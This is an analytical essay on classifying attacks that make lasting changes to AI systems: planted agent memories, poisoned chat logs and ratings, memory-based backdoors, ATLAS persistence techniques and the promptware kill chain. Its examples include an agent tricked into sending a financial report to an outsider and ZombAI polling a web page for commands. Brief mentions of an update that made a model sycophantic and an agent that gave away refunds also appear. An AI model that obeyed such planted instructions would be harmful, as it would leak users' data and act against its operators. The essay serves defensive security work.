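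Keeping a record of a lesson's descendants would make deletion more thorough, but it might also delete too much. Lin and colleagues tested LinEra, a system that treats everything the agent could see while writing a memory as one of that memory's sources. When the agent summarised whole sessions, deleting 1% of the original conversation turns erased 73% of the memories derived from them, and the agent's score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When it wrote each memory from only four turns, the same deletion erased 3.8%, and the score barely changed. An agent that loads all its skills every time is closer to the whole-session case, since almost everything it writes after a bad lesson could count as a descendant.

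## Can the two-stage split be kept with amendments?

A security team can keep the two-stage split if it adds details the labels leave out, such as which part of the system an attack changes or when the harm appears. There are at least three ways to do this, and each has a drawback.

### The case for keeping it

The best argument for the split is that, if a model doesn't change during use, a defender can infer the attacker's access and costs, the team responsible and the repair from a single label, "training" or "deployment".

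Most attacks researchers study still fit under one label. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), which used a language model to extract and classify attacks, found 2,521 groups of inference-time attacks and 414 types of training attacks. It left the training attacks out of its taxonomy because they "require a fundamentally different threat model".

These counts are weak evidence about the hard cases, though. The paper treats an attack as inference-time if it goes through the model's input interface and needs no access to the weights or the training pipeline. A planted memory meets that definition, so the 2,521 groups may include attacks that make lasting changes.

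Still, "deployment-time" describes the person who plants a memory quite accurately. Dash and colleagues assume an attacker who can't read or edit the agent's memory, change its system prompt, write in the user's name or see its reasoning. An attacker using ordinary prompt injection could have equally little access. The label is inaccurate only for the repair, because ending the session doesn't remove the memory.

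A shared vocabulary also has value. Vassilev and colleagues wrote NIST's taxonomy partly because security specialists and machine learning researchers used different terms, in a field that had produced more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024. They gave each attack type an identification number that other documents can cite. Anyone who replaced the scheme would have to translate any references to those numbers, and the replacement would have borderline cases too. An attack whose stage is unclear still has a place in NIST's taxonomy, because stage is only one of its labels.

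### How NIST handles the awkward cases

Backdoor attacks need one step in training and one in deployment. NIST's taxonomy handles them by listing what the attacker has to control. In the part on predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues call them "the only attacks in the literature" that require control of both training and test data.

An attacker can now build something very similar to a backdoor without touching the training data. *A Survey on Agentic Security* describes AgentPoison, a 2024 attack that plants records in an agent's memory or document collection and links them to a trigger. With fewer than 0.1% of the entries poisoned, the complete attack succeeded 62.6% of the time. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) classes attacks of this kind as backdoors even though they don't change the model's parameters. AgentPoison doesn't contradict NIST's statement, because a memory isn't training data in NIST's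 sense. But it has the same two steps as a backdoor, and under the two-stage split both happen during deployment.

Agent memory gets much less attention. NIST's section on agents is two paragraphs long and mentions memory once, as a feature that agents may have. The closest entry to memory poisoning is on knowledge base poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues describe research on agent security as "still in its early stages", which was a fair description in March 2025.

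NIST said it would update the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues as new attacks emerged, but its page for the taxonomy still lists the March 2025 edition, with notes on corrections from that April and June. The CAISI document mentioned earlier, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), covers agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. Its questions cover how developers should patch and update agents but don't mention agent memory.

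### Adding more stages

Two examples are useful for testing the possible amendments:

- *A planted memory.* In March, a company's agent reads an outsider's document and saves an instruction to send a copy of the year-end financial report to a certain address. In December, an employee asks for the report and the agent sends the copy. This is adapted from a month-end example in *MemPoison*, which points out that checking the agent's behaviour when it saves the record won't reveal the attack.
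- *A poisoned log.* In the earlier example, an attacker writes a false claim in a chat in March, and the provider trains on it in September and releases the new model in December.

The most obvious amendment is to add stages. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, sets out five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. For each principle, it generally names the groups with primary responsibility, such as developers or the organisations that operate the system.

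The standard covers the poisoned log fairly well. It requires checks on the data when developers design a model and again when they revise it in response to user feedback or continuous learning. Training on old chats would presumably count as such a revision. ETSI also recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security tests.

The ETSI standard has no equivalent rule for the planted memory. It doesn't mention agent memory, and saving one note is neither a revision of the model nor a major update. The company would have to rely on general duties, such as logging what the system does and checking the logs for unexpected behaviour, and it might not notice anything until December.

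*LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, guidance from the security non-profit OWASP, divides poisoning into pre-training, fine-tuning and *embedding*. Embedding converts text into vectors, lists of numbers that let software search the text by meaning. The poisoned log belongs under pre-training or fine-tuning, depending on how the provider uses it. The planted memory fits under embedding if the agent stores its memories as vectors, but an identical note in a plain text file has no obvious place.

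OWASP also recommends storing information from users in a vector database so that developers can change it without retraining the model. This makes a bad entry easier to remove, but it also creates the kind of store that memory attacks exploit.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes eight stages, from data collection to maintenance, and one of them covers memory and document retrieval. The planted memory fits easily in that stage. But the stage is a part of the system rather than a period of time, because an agent writes to its memory while it handles prompts, and the survey lists prompt handling as a separate stage. The survey says that its stages are "not merely chronological" and treats them as security boundaries too.

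The poisoned log is harder to place because a list of stages implies an order. The attacker types the claim while using a finished model, which is a late stage, and the provider then collects it as data, which is the first stage. Both labels are correct, but they apply to different versions of the model. The classification would need to record the version as well as the stage, and recording the version would help the original two-stage split just as much.

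Extra stages can also overlap. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) separates inference from deployment but lists membership inference (determining whether a particular record was in the training data) as an attack under both.

### Giving each component its own stages

Another amendment is to assign stages to each component instead of to the whole system. A component would be in training when something changes it and in deployment when the system uses it. Saving a memory would then count as training the memory store, even if the model's weights never change.

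OWASP's *Development-time threats* supports this approach. Developers normally keep training data in the development environment, but OWASP notes some exceptions, including models that train continuously on data from live use. It also concludes that documents that software retrieves and adds to a prompt need the same security controls as training data because they too control the model's behaviour, a reason that also applies to memories.

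The attacks in *MemForm* (2026), the benchmark for poisoning the way agents form memories, roughly correspond to attacks on training. Some influence the experiences that the agent learns from, which is like poisoning training examples. Others change which experiences the agent keeps, or their order, which is like interfering with the selection or order of training data. One writes directly to the memory, which is like editing a model's weights.

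Under this amendment, the planted memory is a deployment-time attack on the model and a training-time attack on the memory store. Both labels are useful. The first shows that the attacker only had to get the agent to read a document. The second suggests that the company should inspect what goes into the store and keep a clean copy to restore, as it would with training data.

The March chat happens during the current model's deployment, and the September run is part of the next model's training. How to classify the six months in between depends on whether the log counts as a component. If it does, the attacker changed a component in March, and somebody should be responsible for checking the log before September. If it doesn't, the classification shows no lasting change until the training run.

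Defenders would therefore have to agree on a list of components from many candidates. The lifecycle survey lists seven things an attacker can poison, including tool descriptions, the benchmarks developers use for testing, and monitoring logs. OWASP's advice on agents also covers system prompts, reward functions and libraries of plans.

Organisations that follow ETSI's standard already have to keep an inventory of their assets and the dependencies between them. But each organisation writes its own inventory, so two companies could classify the same attack differently because only one had listed its chat logs. A standard list would solve this, though somebody would have to update it whenever developers invented a new kind of data store.

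### Recording two dates

A third amendment is to record write time and effect time in separate fields. Several papers from 2026 describe attacks on agents this way. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an agent reads a malicious document at time $t_1$ and stores the false claim that a user called Alice has temporary administrator rights to every database. Later, at $t_2$, Alice asks for some data and the agent gives her access she shouldn't have. Nobody needs to attack the agent at $t_2$, so a test that covers only that moment can miss the cause.

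*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) sorts attacks into three classes by whether the harm occurs within the same call to the model, later in the same session, or in a future session. According to the survey, most existing defences target the first class.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) has a simpler version, which keeps the division between learning and inference and adds a second label, transient or persistent. A planted memory can then be labelled a persistent inference attack, which the two-stage split cannot express. This is probably the easiest change to make to an existing taxonomy, but it doesn't record how much time passes before the attacker's material has an effect.

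With both dates, a defender can see that the planted memory and the poisoned log each leave about nine months for somebody to find them. The dates don't show that the provider has only until September to keep the chat out of the new model's weights. A third date would fix this for the log, but some attacks involve more than three dates. In some of *MemPoison*'s tests, the attacker splits a harmful instruction among several records, each plausible by itself, and plants them at different times.

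A stored record can also change before it has any effect. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), which presents a memory attack called GhostWriter, notes that some agents summarise their memories or merge new details into old ones. Each rewrite could count as another write time. GhostWriter's planted memory does nothing until the user makes a suitable request, such as asking the agent to send an email or schedule a meeting, so an investigator who finds it before then has a write time to record but no effect time.

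The larger problem is that the dates don't show what the attacker changed. The planted memory and the poisoned log would both be entered as March and December, but repairing the memory means deleting a record, while repairing the damage from the log means retraining or replacing a model. They also need different detection methods. The survey that classifies attacks by their gap notes that malicious material in a model's weights leaves no trail in the agent's memory, so defences that look for attacks across sessions can't detect it.

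## Does the idea of persistence from cybersecurity capture these attacks?

In cybersecurity, *persistence* means keeping access to a system through restarts, password changes and other interruptions. The definition doesn't depend on when the intruder got in, so it can cover both the planted memory and the poisoned log. It therefore describes what the two attacks have in common better than either stage label does. But some lasting changes to AI systems involve no intruder, and others leave the attacker with no access.

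### Tactics and techniques

Security teams know persistence mainly from ATT&CK, a catalogue of intruders' behaviour run by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as a common language for defenders, based on real-world observations.

In ATT&CK, a *tactic* is what the attacker is trying to achieve at a particular step, and a *technique* is a way of achieving it. Suppose an intruder has stolen an employee's password and uses it to create a second account. Creating the account is a technique for the tactic called Persistence, because the intruder wants to keep access after the employee changes the password. Setting a malicious program to run whenever the computer starts is another technique for the same tactic. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 edition has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for attacks on organisations' networks.

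MITRE also runs ATLAS, a similar catalogue for attacks on AI systems, and Persistence is one of its 16 tactics. *ATLAS* (2026) defines it much as ATT&CK does, as keeping access across restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. It adds that attackers often leave behind "modified ML artifacts such as poisoned training data or manipulated AI models".

### Weights and memories under one tactic

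ATLAS's July 2026 data file has nine techniques under Persistence, not counting subtypes. They include:

| Technique | What the attacker changes | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulate AI Model | Weights, architecture, or other contents of the model's files | May 2021 |
| Training Data Poisoning (formerly Poison Training Data) | Training examples, labels or feedback | May 2021 |
| RAG Poisoning | Documents that a system searches when it answers | March 2025 |
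| AI Agent Context Poisoning | An agent's memory, or a conversation thread | September 2025 |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration | Settings, including the system prompt | September 2025 |
| Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | Emails, support tickets and shared files that an AI system may read later | October 2025 |
| AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | Data that an agent reaches through a tool | November 2025 |
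| AI Agent Tool Poisoning | The tools themselves, including skills | March 2026 |

In ATLAS, the planted memory belongs under AI Agent Context Poisoning, which has one subtype for memory and another for threads. The poisoned log belongs under Training Data Poisoning. The two-stage split would separate these attacks, but ATLAS puts them under the same tactic.

This coverage is recent. The two techniques from 2021 concern models and their training data. MITRE began adding agent techniques with a release in September 2025, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) credits to a collaboration with the security company Zenity. Zenity counts 14 new techniques and subtypes from the joint work, including context poisoning.

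One subtype of Manipulate AI Model, which MITRE added in July 2026, fits neither half of the split well. Some model files contain a template that the software uses to assemble each prompt. An attacker who alters the template can insert a hidden instruction into every later request without changing the weights.

The tactic also separates most lasting attacks from momentary ones. MITRE puts ordinary prompt injection under a different tactic, Execution, and doesn't list evasion under Persistence either. But the boundary doesn't quite match that of durable influence, because the Thread subtype covers malicious instructions that are still in the context of a long conversation.

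### The promptware kill chain

Some researchers have applied the same vocabulary to prompt injection. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argue that many attacks known as prompt injection now work more like malware. They call these attacks *promptware* and divide them into seven stages:

1. *Initial access.* The attacker gets a malicious prompt into the model's context.
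2. *Privilege escalation.* The prompt gets the model to do something that its training or instructions forbid.
3. *Reconnaissance.* The prompt has the model find out which files, tools and data it can reach.
4. *Persistence.* The malicious instruction survives beyond a single response.
5. *Command and control.* The attacker sends the compromised system new orders.
6. *Lateral movement.* The attack spreads to other agents, users or applications.
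7. *Actions on objective.* The attacker gets what they wanted, such as stolen data or money.

An attack can skip stages. Command and control is the only one that requires persistence.

Brodt and colleagues classified 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. By their table, 17 reached persistence: none of the three from 2023, five of the 12 from 2024, and 12 of the 21 since then. They persisted in different ways:

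| Where the instruction stayed | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Material that the application searches or reads again (*retrieval-dependent*) | 9 | Morris II, a worm that waits in stored email and copies itself into outgoing messages |
| The application's own long-term memory (*retrieval-independent*) | 6 | SpAIware, which used a web page to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory |
| A code repository | 1 | AgentHopper, a worm that spreads between coding assistants |
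| The current session | 1 | Reprompt, an attack on Microsoft Copilot |

The Reprompt case is a doubtful example of persistence, because Brodt and colleagues define persistence as surviving across sessions. In the nine retrieval-dependent cases, the assistant itself may not have changed. The malicious email or document stays where the attacker put it, and the assistant keeps reading it. The remaining six cases resemble a planted memory.

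These counts show that persistence is common among the best-known attacks, but not how common it is in practice, because the paper covers prominent cases, many of which were researchers' demonstrations.

Brodt and colleagues also write that retrieval-independent persistence guarantees that the instruction will come back. This is true of a memory that the software loads into every conversation, but not of designs such as Mem0, which fetch only some memories.

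None of the 17 attacks changed a model's weights, because the definition of promptware covers only inputs that manipulate a model during inference. The kill chain therefore has a Persistence stage but covers only deployment, while ATLAS covers both training and deployment.

OWASP also recognises the problem in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, under the entry Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06). A guide to the list, *ASI06*, notes that persistent memory breaks the assumption in the guide's earlier chapters that each request starts afresh. OWASP covers poisoned training data in a separate list, so it has no single heading equivalent to ATLAS's Persistence.

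### Lasting harm that nobody intended

In cybersecurity, persistence is a tactic that describes an attacker's purpose of keeping a foothold, so it doesn't cover lasting changes that cause harm without an attacker. For example, the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic drew partly on honest ratings, and the agent that learned to give away refunds had only pleased a customer.

MITRE could fairly answer that ATLAS catalogues adversaries' behaviour and was never meant to cover accidents, but an investigator often can't tell an accident from an attack. If a hospital's agent misapplies the rule "Count each patient only once", a colleague or an attacker may have taught it that rule. The record and the repair look the same in both cases.

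Purpose can also be a poor guide when there is an attacker. Suppose someone hides an instruction in a long document to get an agent to email them a file that day. If the document triggers compaction and the summary preserves the instruction, the attack leaves a lasting memory that the attacker didn't plan. An analyst who goes by the attacker's goal might record only the theft and leave the memory in place.

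The reverse happens when an attacker wants lasting damage but not access. Cong and colleagues sent ten noisy pictures to an adapting classifier, which lowered its accuracy on later pictures. ATLAS has a technique for degrading a model with hostile inputs, Erode AI Model Integrity, but MITRE lists it under Impact, the tactic for disruption and damage. MITRE allows a technique to have more than one tactic. Manipulate AI Model, for example, also appears under AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations for an attack. Listing Erode AI Model Integrity under a second tactic could therefore solve this particular problem.

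### How long, how far and how to remove it

The Persistence label doesn't distinguish an instruction that lasts for one conversation from a backdoor that lasts as long as the model. It also doesn't show how many people each one affects.

MITRE's descriptions of individual techniques include some information about duration and reach. They note that a chatbot's memory typically sits in a database for one user, while a poisoned thread in a shared Slack channel can affect everyone in it. A changed configuration file can outlast any single agent and affect all the agents that share it. But the data file has no fields for duration or reach, so a security team can't use it to list, for example, every technique that affects other customers.

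The label isn't much help with removal either, because it covers both planted notes and poisoned weights. ATLAS lists mitigations separately, with 26 in the September 2025 release. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive measures, is less complete. Its pages for *AI Agent Context Poisoning* and *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* list no *artifacts* (the files, processes and other objects that connect an attack to its countermeasures), and the first page includes a request for readers to contribute some.

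### A foothold or a changed disposition

An intruder with a foothold in a system can come back and do something new. A 2024 demonstration called ZombAI gave an attacker this kind of access to ChatGPT by planting a memory with instructions to keep checking a page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, for new commands. The attacker could then change the commands at any time by editing the page.

Most of the attacks covered so far don't work like this. Someone who teaches a model that a "wag" is an African animal, or gets an assistant to recommend a certain company, has changed the system's *disposition*, meaning how it tends to respond. They can't use that change to log in or send new orders, but the false answers will continue even if they never interact with the system again. The *ASI06* guide similarly notes that an attacker only has to poison memory once and doesn't need ongoing access.

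Brodt and colleagues mark only two of the 17 persistent attacks in the promptware study as reaching command and control: ZombAI and Reprompt, whose hold lasted only for a session. The other 15 left malicious text behind without giving the attacker a way to update it, although several kept sending stolen data.

Hosted fine-tuning fits the idea of a foothold even less well. MITRE's entry for poisoning a model includes further fine-tuning, so a customer who trains away a model's refusals would be classed under Persistence. But that customer already has an account and isn't trying to keep access after a password change.

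To remove an intruder, a security team typically closes connections, disables accounts and changes passwords. Blocking the GitHub page would have stopped new instructions in the ZombAI attack, but the planted memory would have remained. When an attack leaves a false fact in a model's weights, there is no intruder left to remove, so none of these steps corrects it.

Among MITRE's newer entries, the one for context poisoning already describes persistently changing an agent's behaviour, and the current one for tool poisoning refers to persistent influence over an agent's actions. Only the definition of the persistence tactic is still about keeping access. A definition based on influence would clearly cover false facts and planted preferences, but it would still leave out harm that nobody intended.

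### What incident responders need

These objections may expect too much of a framework for incident response. A responder who finds a planted memory will delete it, so how long it would have lasted makes little difference to them. They also need to look for anything else the attacker may have left behind, and the Persistence tactic is a useful prompt for that search.

Responders already use ATLAS this way. MITRE (2026) mapped incidents involving OpenClaw to ATLAS's tactics and techniques to find *chokepoints*, the techniques attackers depend on, which defenders could therefore focus on blocking. OpenClaw organises part of its threat model under the Persistence tactic, with entries for malicious skills, poisoned skill updates and tampering with an agent's configuration. For each threat, it lists the affected components, current mitigations, remaining risk and recommendations. A short label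 is enough if the people who run the system add such details.

That defence works once responders know they are dealing with an attack. It is less convincing for a developer deciding beforehand what an agent may save, since a careless user's rule and an attacker's rule arrive by the same route. It also helps little at the start of an investigation. When a new model starts repeating a false claim, the provider doesn't know whether a planted chat, biased ratings or an honest mistake in the data caused it, and has to find out what changed before asking whether anyone wanted the change to last.

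## Is it better to ask whether an attack changes what the system learns?

Asking whether an attack changes what the system learns works well for ratings, chat logs and fine-tuning, because the answer doesn't depend on when the attacker acts. It works less well for agent memory, where the answer depends on whether stored notes count as something the system has learned. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues made this question part of their classification of attacks in 2006, and many later authors replaced it with a distinction based on when the attack happens.

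### Causative and exploratory attacks

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues divided attacks by their *influence*. A *causative* attack changes training by influencing the training data. An *exploratory* attack does not change training and uses other methods, such as sending the system test inputs to find out what it gets wrong.

Influence is one of three axes. The second separates *integrity* attacks, which get something harmful past the system, from *availability* attacks, which cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable. The third separates *targeted* attacks, which concern one input or a few, from *indiscriminate* attacks, which concern a broad class of inputs. The axes are independent, so they give eight classes of attack. For example, the dictionary attack on SpamBayes is a causative, indiscriminate attack on availability.

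### The two games

In 2010, Barreno and colleagues described each kind of influence as a game between an attacker and a defender. The exploratory game goes as follows:

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm $H$.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure $A_E$ for producing the inputs that the finished classifier will face.
3. The training set $X$ comes from a distribution $P_T$ that the attacker doesn't control.
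4. Training produces the classifier, $f = H(X)$.
5. The attacker's procedure sets the evaluation distribution, $P_E = A_E(X, f)$, using whatever the attacker knows about the training data and the classifier.
6. The classifier labels a set of inputs $E$ from $P_E$, and the defender pays a cost for its mistakes.

In the causative game, the attacker chooses a second procedure, $A_T$, at step 2. This procedure sets $P_T$, so the attacker influences $X$ before the defender computes $f = H(X)$. The other steps stay the same.

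A spammer could play either game. In the exploratory game, the spammer swaps suspicious words for synonyms until a message gets through, and the filter doesn't change. Barreno and colleagues' causative example, which they call "the spam foretold", is the watch advertisement trick described earlier. The spammer's harmless message goes into $X$, the filter retrains, and the advertisement then arrives as part of $E$.

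### Why influence isn't a date

In both games, training comes before evaluation only within a single round, so the causative game isn't just another name for a training-time attack. Barreno and colleagues also consider an iterated game, in which rounds repeat and both players remember earlier ones. They note that a classifier may "periodically interleave training steps with the evaluation" and retrain on old and new data. One email can therefore belong to $E$ in one round and to $X$ in the next. For example, the filter might label the spammer's harmless message when it arrives on Tuesday, then train on it on Sunday.

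They also describe a game for online learning, in which the defender combines the predictions of several classifiers and adjusts the combination after every input. In this game, the attacker chooses only one distribution per round, because the same inputs are used for both evaluation and training.

The 2006 paper had already warned that online learning "potentially simplifies causative attacks". Its main calculation concerns an anomaly detector that retrains on whatever points it has accepted as normal. If the attacker supplies all the data and wants to move the detector's centre by $D$ radii over $T$ rounds of retraining, the number of points needed is at least

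$$\left(\frac{T-1}{T-D}\right)^{T-1}$$

For a distance of five radii, that is 3,125 points over six rounds but only 166 over 11 rounds. Barreno and colleagues call this a causative attack, although the attacker just sends traffic to a working detector.

Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), including three of the original authors, tested a similar attack in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which has the same title as NIST's taxonomy. Their detector looked for denial-of-service attacks on a large network and retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, excluding anything it had flagged. In the "Boiling Frog" attack, the attacker adds a little junk traffic in the first week and more in each later week. When the junk grew by 5% or 15% a week, within a few weeks the detector missed far more attacks. Slower growth took longer to have this effect but was harder to notice.

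### How later authors turned it into two stages

Many later papers kept the words "causative" and "exploratory" but defined them by the stage at which the attack occurs. *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?* (2019) describes a causative attack as "performed at training time, as opposed to testing time exploratory attacks". *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) assigns causative attacks to the training stage and exploratory attacks to the inference or testing stage.

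A NIST draft did the same. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) refers to "Attacks in the Testing (Inference) phase, also known as Exploratory Attacks" and lists poisoning, "also known as Causative Attacks", under the training phase. NIST replaced the draft in 2023 with an early version of its current taxonomy.

The change wasn't universal. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) specifies that the training in a causative attack may be "offline or online". The change was also mostly harmless while researchers studied classifiers that developers trained once and then left alone. An attacker can influence what such a classifier learns only by acting before its release, so both definitions sort attacks the same way.

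They differ on live data that a system later trains on, and on one case in the NIST draft. Tabassi and colleagues place "data access" attacks in the training phase. In these attacks, someone copies the training data to build a substitute model for planning later attacks. The theft happens during training but doesn't change what the original model learns, so it isn't causative in the 2006 sense.

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) uses another common definition, which is too narrow in a different way. It calls an attack causative if the attacker can manipulate both training and test data. This covers backdoors, but read literally, it excludes an attacker who submits false ratings and can't control what other users will ask. Huang, Joseph and colleagues avoid this problem by noting that some causative attackers control only the training data.

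### Ratings, logs and fine-tuning

Poisoned ratings and chat logs are causative in the original sense, even though the attacker sends them through a finished product. They are part of $X$, the provider's training method is $H$, and the next released model is $f$. A hosted fine-tuning job is also causative, and there the customer chooses all of the new training data.

Huang, Joseph and colleagues came close to predicting the attack on ratings. They thought the users of a small organisation's spam filter were unlikely to mislabel messages on purpose, but noted that many users of web-based mail services may be malicious and might do so. They left the problem to future work.

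When nobody knows whether there was an attacker, the criterion of influence on learning is also easier to apply than that of persistence. Honest thumbs-up ratings enter $X$ by the same route as dishonest ones, and a provider can check whether either kind changed $f$ without knowing why people gave them.

Labelling the attack may have to wait, though, because nobody can know whether the false claim in the March chat will influence learning until the provider selects its training data in September. If the provider leaves the chat out, the attacker has attempted a causative attack but failed.

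### Is a memory part of what the system has learned?

Agent memory is harder to classify because $f$ could mean the weights alone or the weights together with the memory. In the earlier example, an agent saves a planted instruction in March, and the instruction makes it send a copy of a financial report to an outsider in December.

If $f$ means the weights alone, the attack is exploratory, because no training run takes place and $X$ and $f$ stay the same. Only the December input changes, since it now includes the attacker's note along with the employee's request. This classification describes the model accurately and correctly implies that retraining won't help. But it puts the planted note in the same class as a sticker on a road sign, even though the note will still be there for the next input.

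If $f$ includes the memory, the attack is causative. The agent's experiences take the place of $X$, and its rule for saving notes becomes part of $H$. *MemForm* describes agents in almost these terms. It writes the memory as $M = F(\text{experiences})$, calls the component that produces the memory a "memory learner", and writes the agent's response to a request $q$ as $B(M, q)$. The model's parameters stay unchanged throughout.

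*MemForm* also checks that the memory is responsible for a bad response. It counts an attack as successful only if the agent responds correctly both with an empty memory and with a memory formed under clean conditions, but responds as the attacker wants with the poisoned memory. The first two conditions rule out requests that the agent would have got wrong anyway.

Including the memory, a store of notes that changes an agent's responses, fits the original definitions better. Barreno and colleagues define $f$ as a function from inputs to labels and $H$ as any method of choosing one, so neither has to involve weights. SpamBayes, for example, essentially learns a table of word counts. The 2006 paper also treats a lookup table of past examples as an extreme case of a learned function, though one that wouldn't generalise to new data.

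Even so, two of the attacks in *MemForm* don't quite fit the causative game. In one, the attacker writes directly to the memory, which sets part of $f$ without going through the training data. In the other, the agent has the same experiences but consolidates them in a different order. The game doesn't account for order, because the attacker chooses only the distribution that the training data comes from.

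Including the memory also makes it unclear where $f$ ends. For example, an email assistant may search the user's inbox before every reply. If the inbox counts as memory, anyone who sends the user an email is training the assistant. If it doesn't, there has to be a reason why a note the assistant copied from an email counts but the email itself doesn't.

### One label for one user or for everyone

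Suppose a drinks company plants a note in the memory of one person's assistant, telling it to recommend the company's brand. A competitor submits enough false ratings to make the next version of a public assistant recommend the competitor's brand to everyone who asks. The first attack affects one user and the second could affect millions, but neither axis separates them. Both are causative if $f$ includes the memory, and both are targeted because each concerns a single topic.

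Barreno and colleagues acknowledge that each axis is a spectrum. The share of the training data that the attacker controls, which is the obvious way to grade influence, measures the attacker's effort rather than how many people the attack reaches. It also doesn't predict the strength of the effect very well, because, as Dash and colleagues point out, a single hostile write to an agent's memory can influence its behaviour over the long term.

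### Learning within one conversation

Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in their context and apply it to the next question, which researchers call *in-context learning*. Suppose a user gives a model a document with five worked invoices, and an attacker has made the same tax error in all of them. The model may copy the error for the rest of that conversation, then handle tax correctly in a new conversation.

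If $f$ means the weights, the model has learned nothing and the attack is exploratory. If $f$ includes everything that affects the next answer, it includes the context, and every message in a conversation is training data for the one after. Almost any prompt injection would then be causative, which would make the distinction useless.

Test-time adaptation has a similar problem. An image classifier that recomputes its averages for each batch, as in Wu and colleagues' experiments, arguably chooses a new $f$ each time and then discards it.

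### Does it help to require that the effect outlast the session?

One possible repair is to call an attack causative only if its effect continues after the session ends. Papers on agent memory already draw a similar line. *MemAudit* (2026) contrasts attacks that act within a single interaction with stored content that can influence decisions "far beyond the original interaction". The table compares this rule with the two meanings of $f$:

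| Attack | $f$ is the weights | $f$ includes the memory | Effect outlasts the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| False worked examples in a document | Exploratory | Exploratory | No |
| Harmful messages to a chat service that trains an adapter for each conversation | Causative | Causative | No |
| Planted memory | Exploratory | Causative | Yes |
| Poisoned ratings or logs | Causative | Causative | Yes, if the provider trains on them |
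| Malicious email that an assistant rereads every day | Exploratory | Unclear | Yes |

The rule sensibly classifies the false invoices, the planted memory, and the ratings and logs, but the adapter is an awkward case. Feng and colleagues' attack works through real training, but its effect ends with the conversation, so under the new rule it isn't causative. That is acceptable if the purpose is to find lasting changes, but "causative" no longer describes the attacks the rule identifies.

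The reread email is a more serious problem. Like the retrieval-dependent attacks in the promptware study, it persists across sessions without changing the assistant. A hostile web page that an agent visits every morning would pass the test for the same reason.

The session is also a poor unit of time. An image classifier that handles batches from many users may not have sessions, while a shared thread in a workplace chat can stay open for months. In a long session, compaction can turn an attacker's instruction into a lasting record before the session ends.

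Durable influence is a better condition because it depends on whether the attack still has an effect once the original input is gone, not on when a session ends. A tester would delete the malicious email and find that the assistant behaves normally, or remove the original text from a long session and find that the summary still affects the agent. In neither case does the tester have to decide what counts as learning. But durable influence groups the planted memory with the poisoned log, although they need different repairs.

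## Is it better to ask which part of the system an attack changes?

Asking which part of the system an attack changes is better for planning a repair, because it separates attacks that need different repairs, such as a planted memory and a poisoned log. But the answer is little help in preventing an attack, and it can change as the attacker's material spreads from one part of the system to another.

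### Seven possible answers

The scheme begins by asking what differs in the system after the attack. There are seven possible answers, from nothing at all to the weights that every user shares. An investigator then records how long the change lasts, whom it reaches, whether people can inspect it and how to undo it. The table gives the usual answers:

| State changed | How long it lasts | Whom it reaches | Can people inspect it? | How to undo it |
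|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing lasting | One response | Whoever gets the response | Nothing to inspect | Nothing to undo |
| Session context | Until the conversation ends | Everyone in the conversation | Usually | Start a new session |
| User memory | Until someone deletes or replaces it | One user | Usually | Delete the record |
| Shared memory | Until someone deletes or replaces it | Everyone who shares the store | Usually | Delete the record |
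| Skills or configuration | Until someone replaces the file | Every agent that loads it | Usually | Restore an earlier version |
| Adapter | Until the provider discards it | Users of that tuned model | Only by testing the model | Delete the adapter |
| Base weights | Until the operator replaces the model or later training reverses the change | Everyone who uses the model | Only by testing the model | Restore earlier weights or retrain |

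These answers can vary by system. The chat service that Feng and colleagues studied discarded its adapter after each conversation, so an attack on that adapter lasted no longer than one on the session context. The last column covers only the system, not actions the agent has already taken.

In the notation used earlier, the scheme splits the system state into parts:

$$s = (c,\ m_{\text{user}},\ m_{\text{shared}},\ k,\ a,\ w)$$

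Here $c$ is the session context, the two $m$ terms are the memories, $k$ is the skills and configuration, $a$ is the adapter and $w$ is the base weights. To find out which part an attack changed, a tester can replace one part with a clean copy, leave the rest alone, and repeat the request. If the bad behaviour stops, that part was at least partly responsible.

### Earlier proposals

This list of seven is new, but most of the ideas behind it come from earlier work. The most similar scheme is in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that update themselves from experience. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* classifies each update by where the agent stores the result and what operation produced it, and compares the storage locations by persistence, observability, authority, scope and reversibility.

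The last four columns of the table cover all of these except authority, meaning whether a stored item may direct the agent's actions or only inform them. Authority is worth recording for agents, since a web page's claim is more dangerous once it becomes a rule. It is hard to apply to weights, because a false claim that a model has learned isn't labelled as evidence or an instruction. Chen and colleagues also treat ordinary model training as mostly outside their subject, so their survey isn't designed for poisoned ratings or chat logs.

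*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* combines its time classes with seven layers of an agent, including the model, the memory and the tools. It supports sorting by component with two real incidents. In one, a connector for the email service Postmark leaked messages by blind copy. In the other, a project file could make GitHub Copilot run an attacker's code. According to the survey, OWASP's older list labels both "insecure plugin design", but the first calls for checking where the connector came from and the second for isolating what the tool returns.

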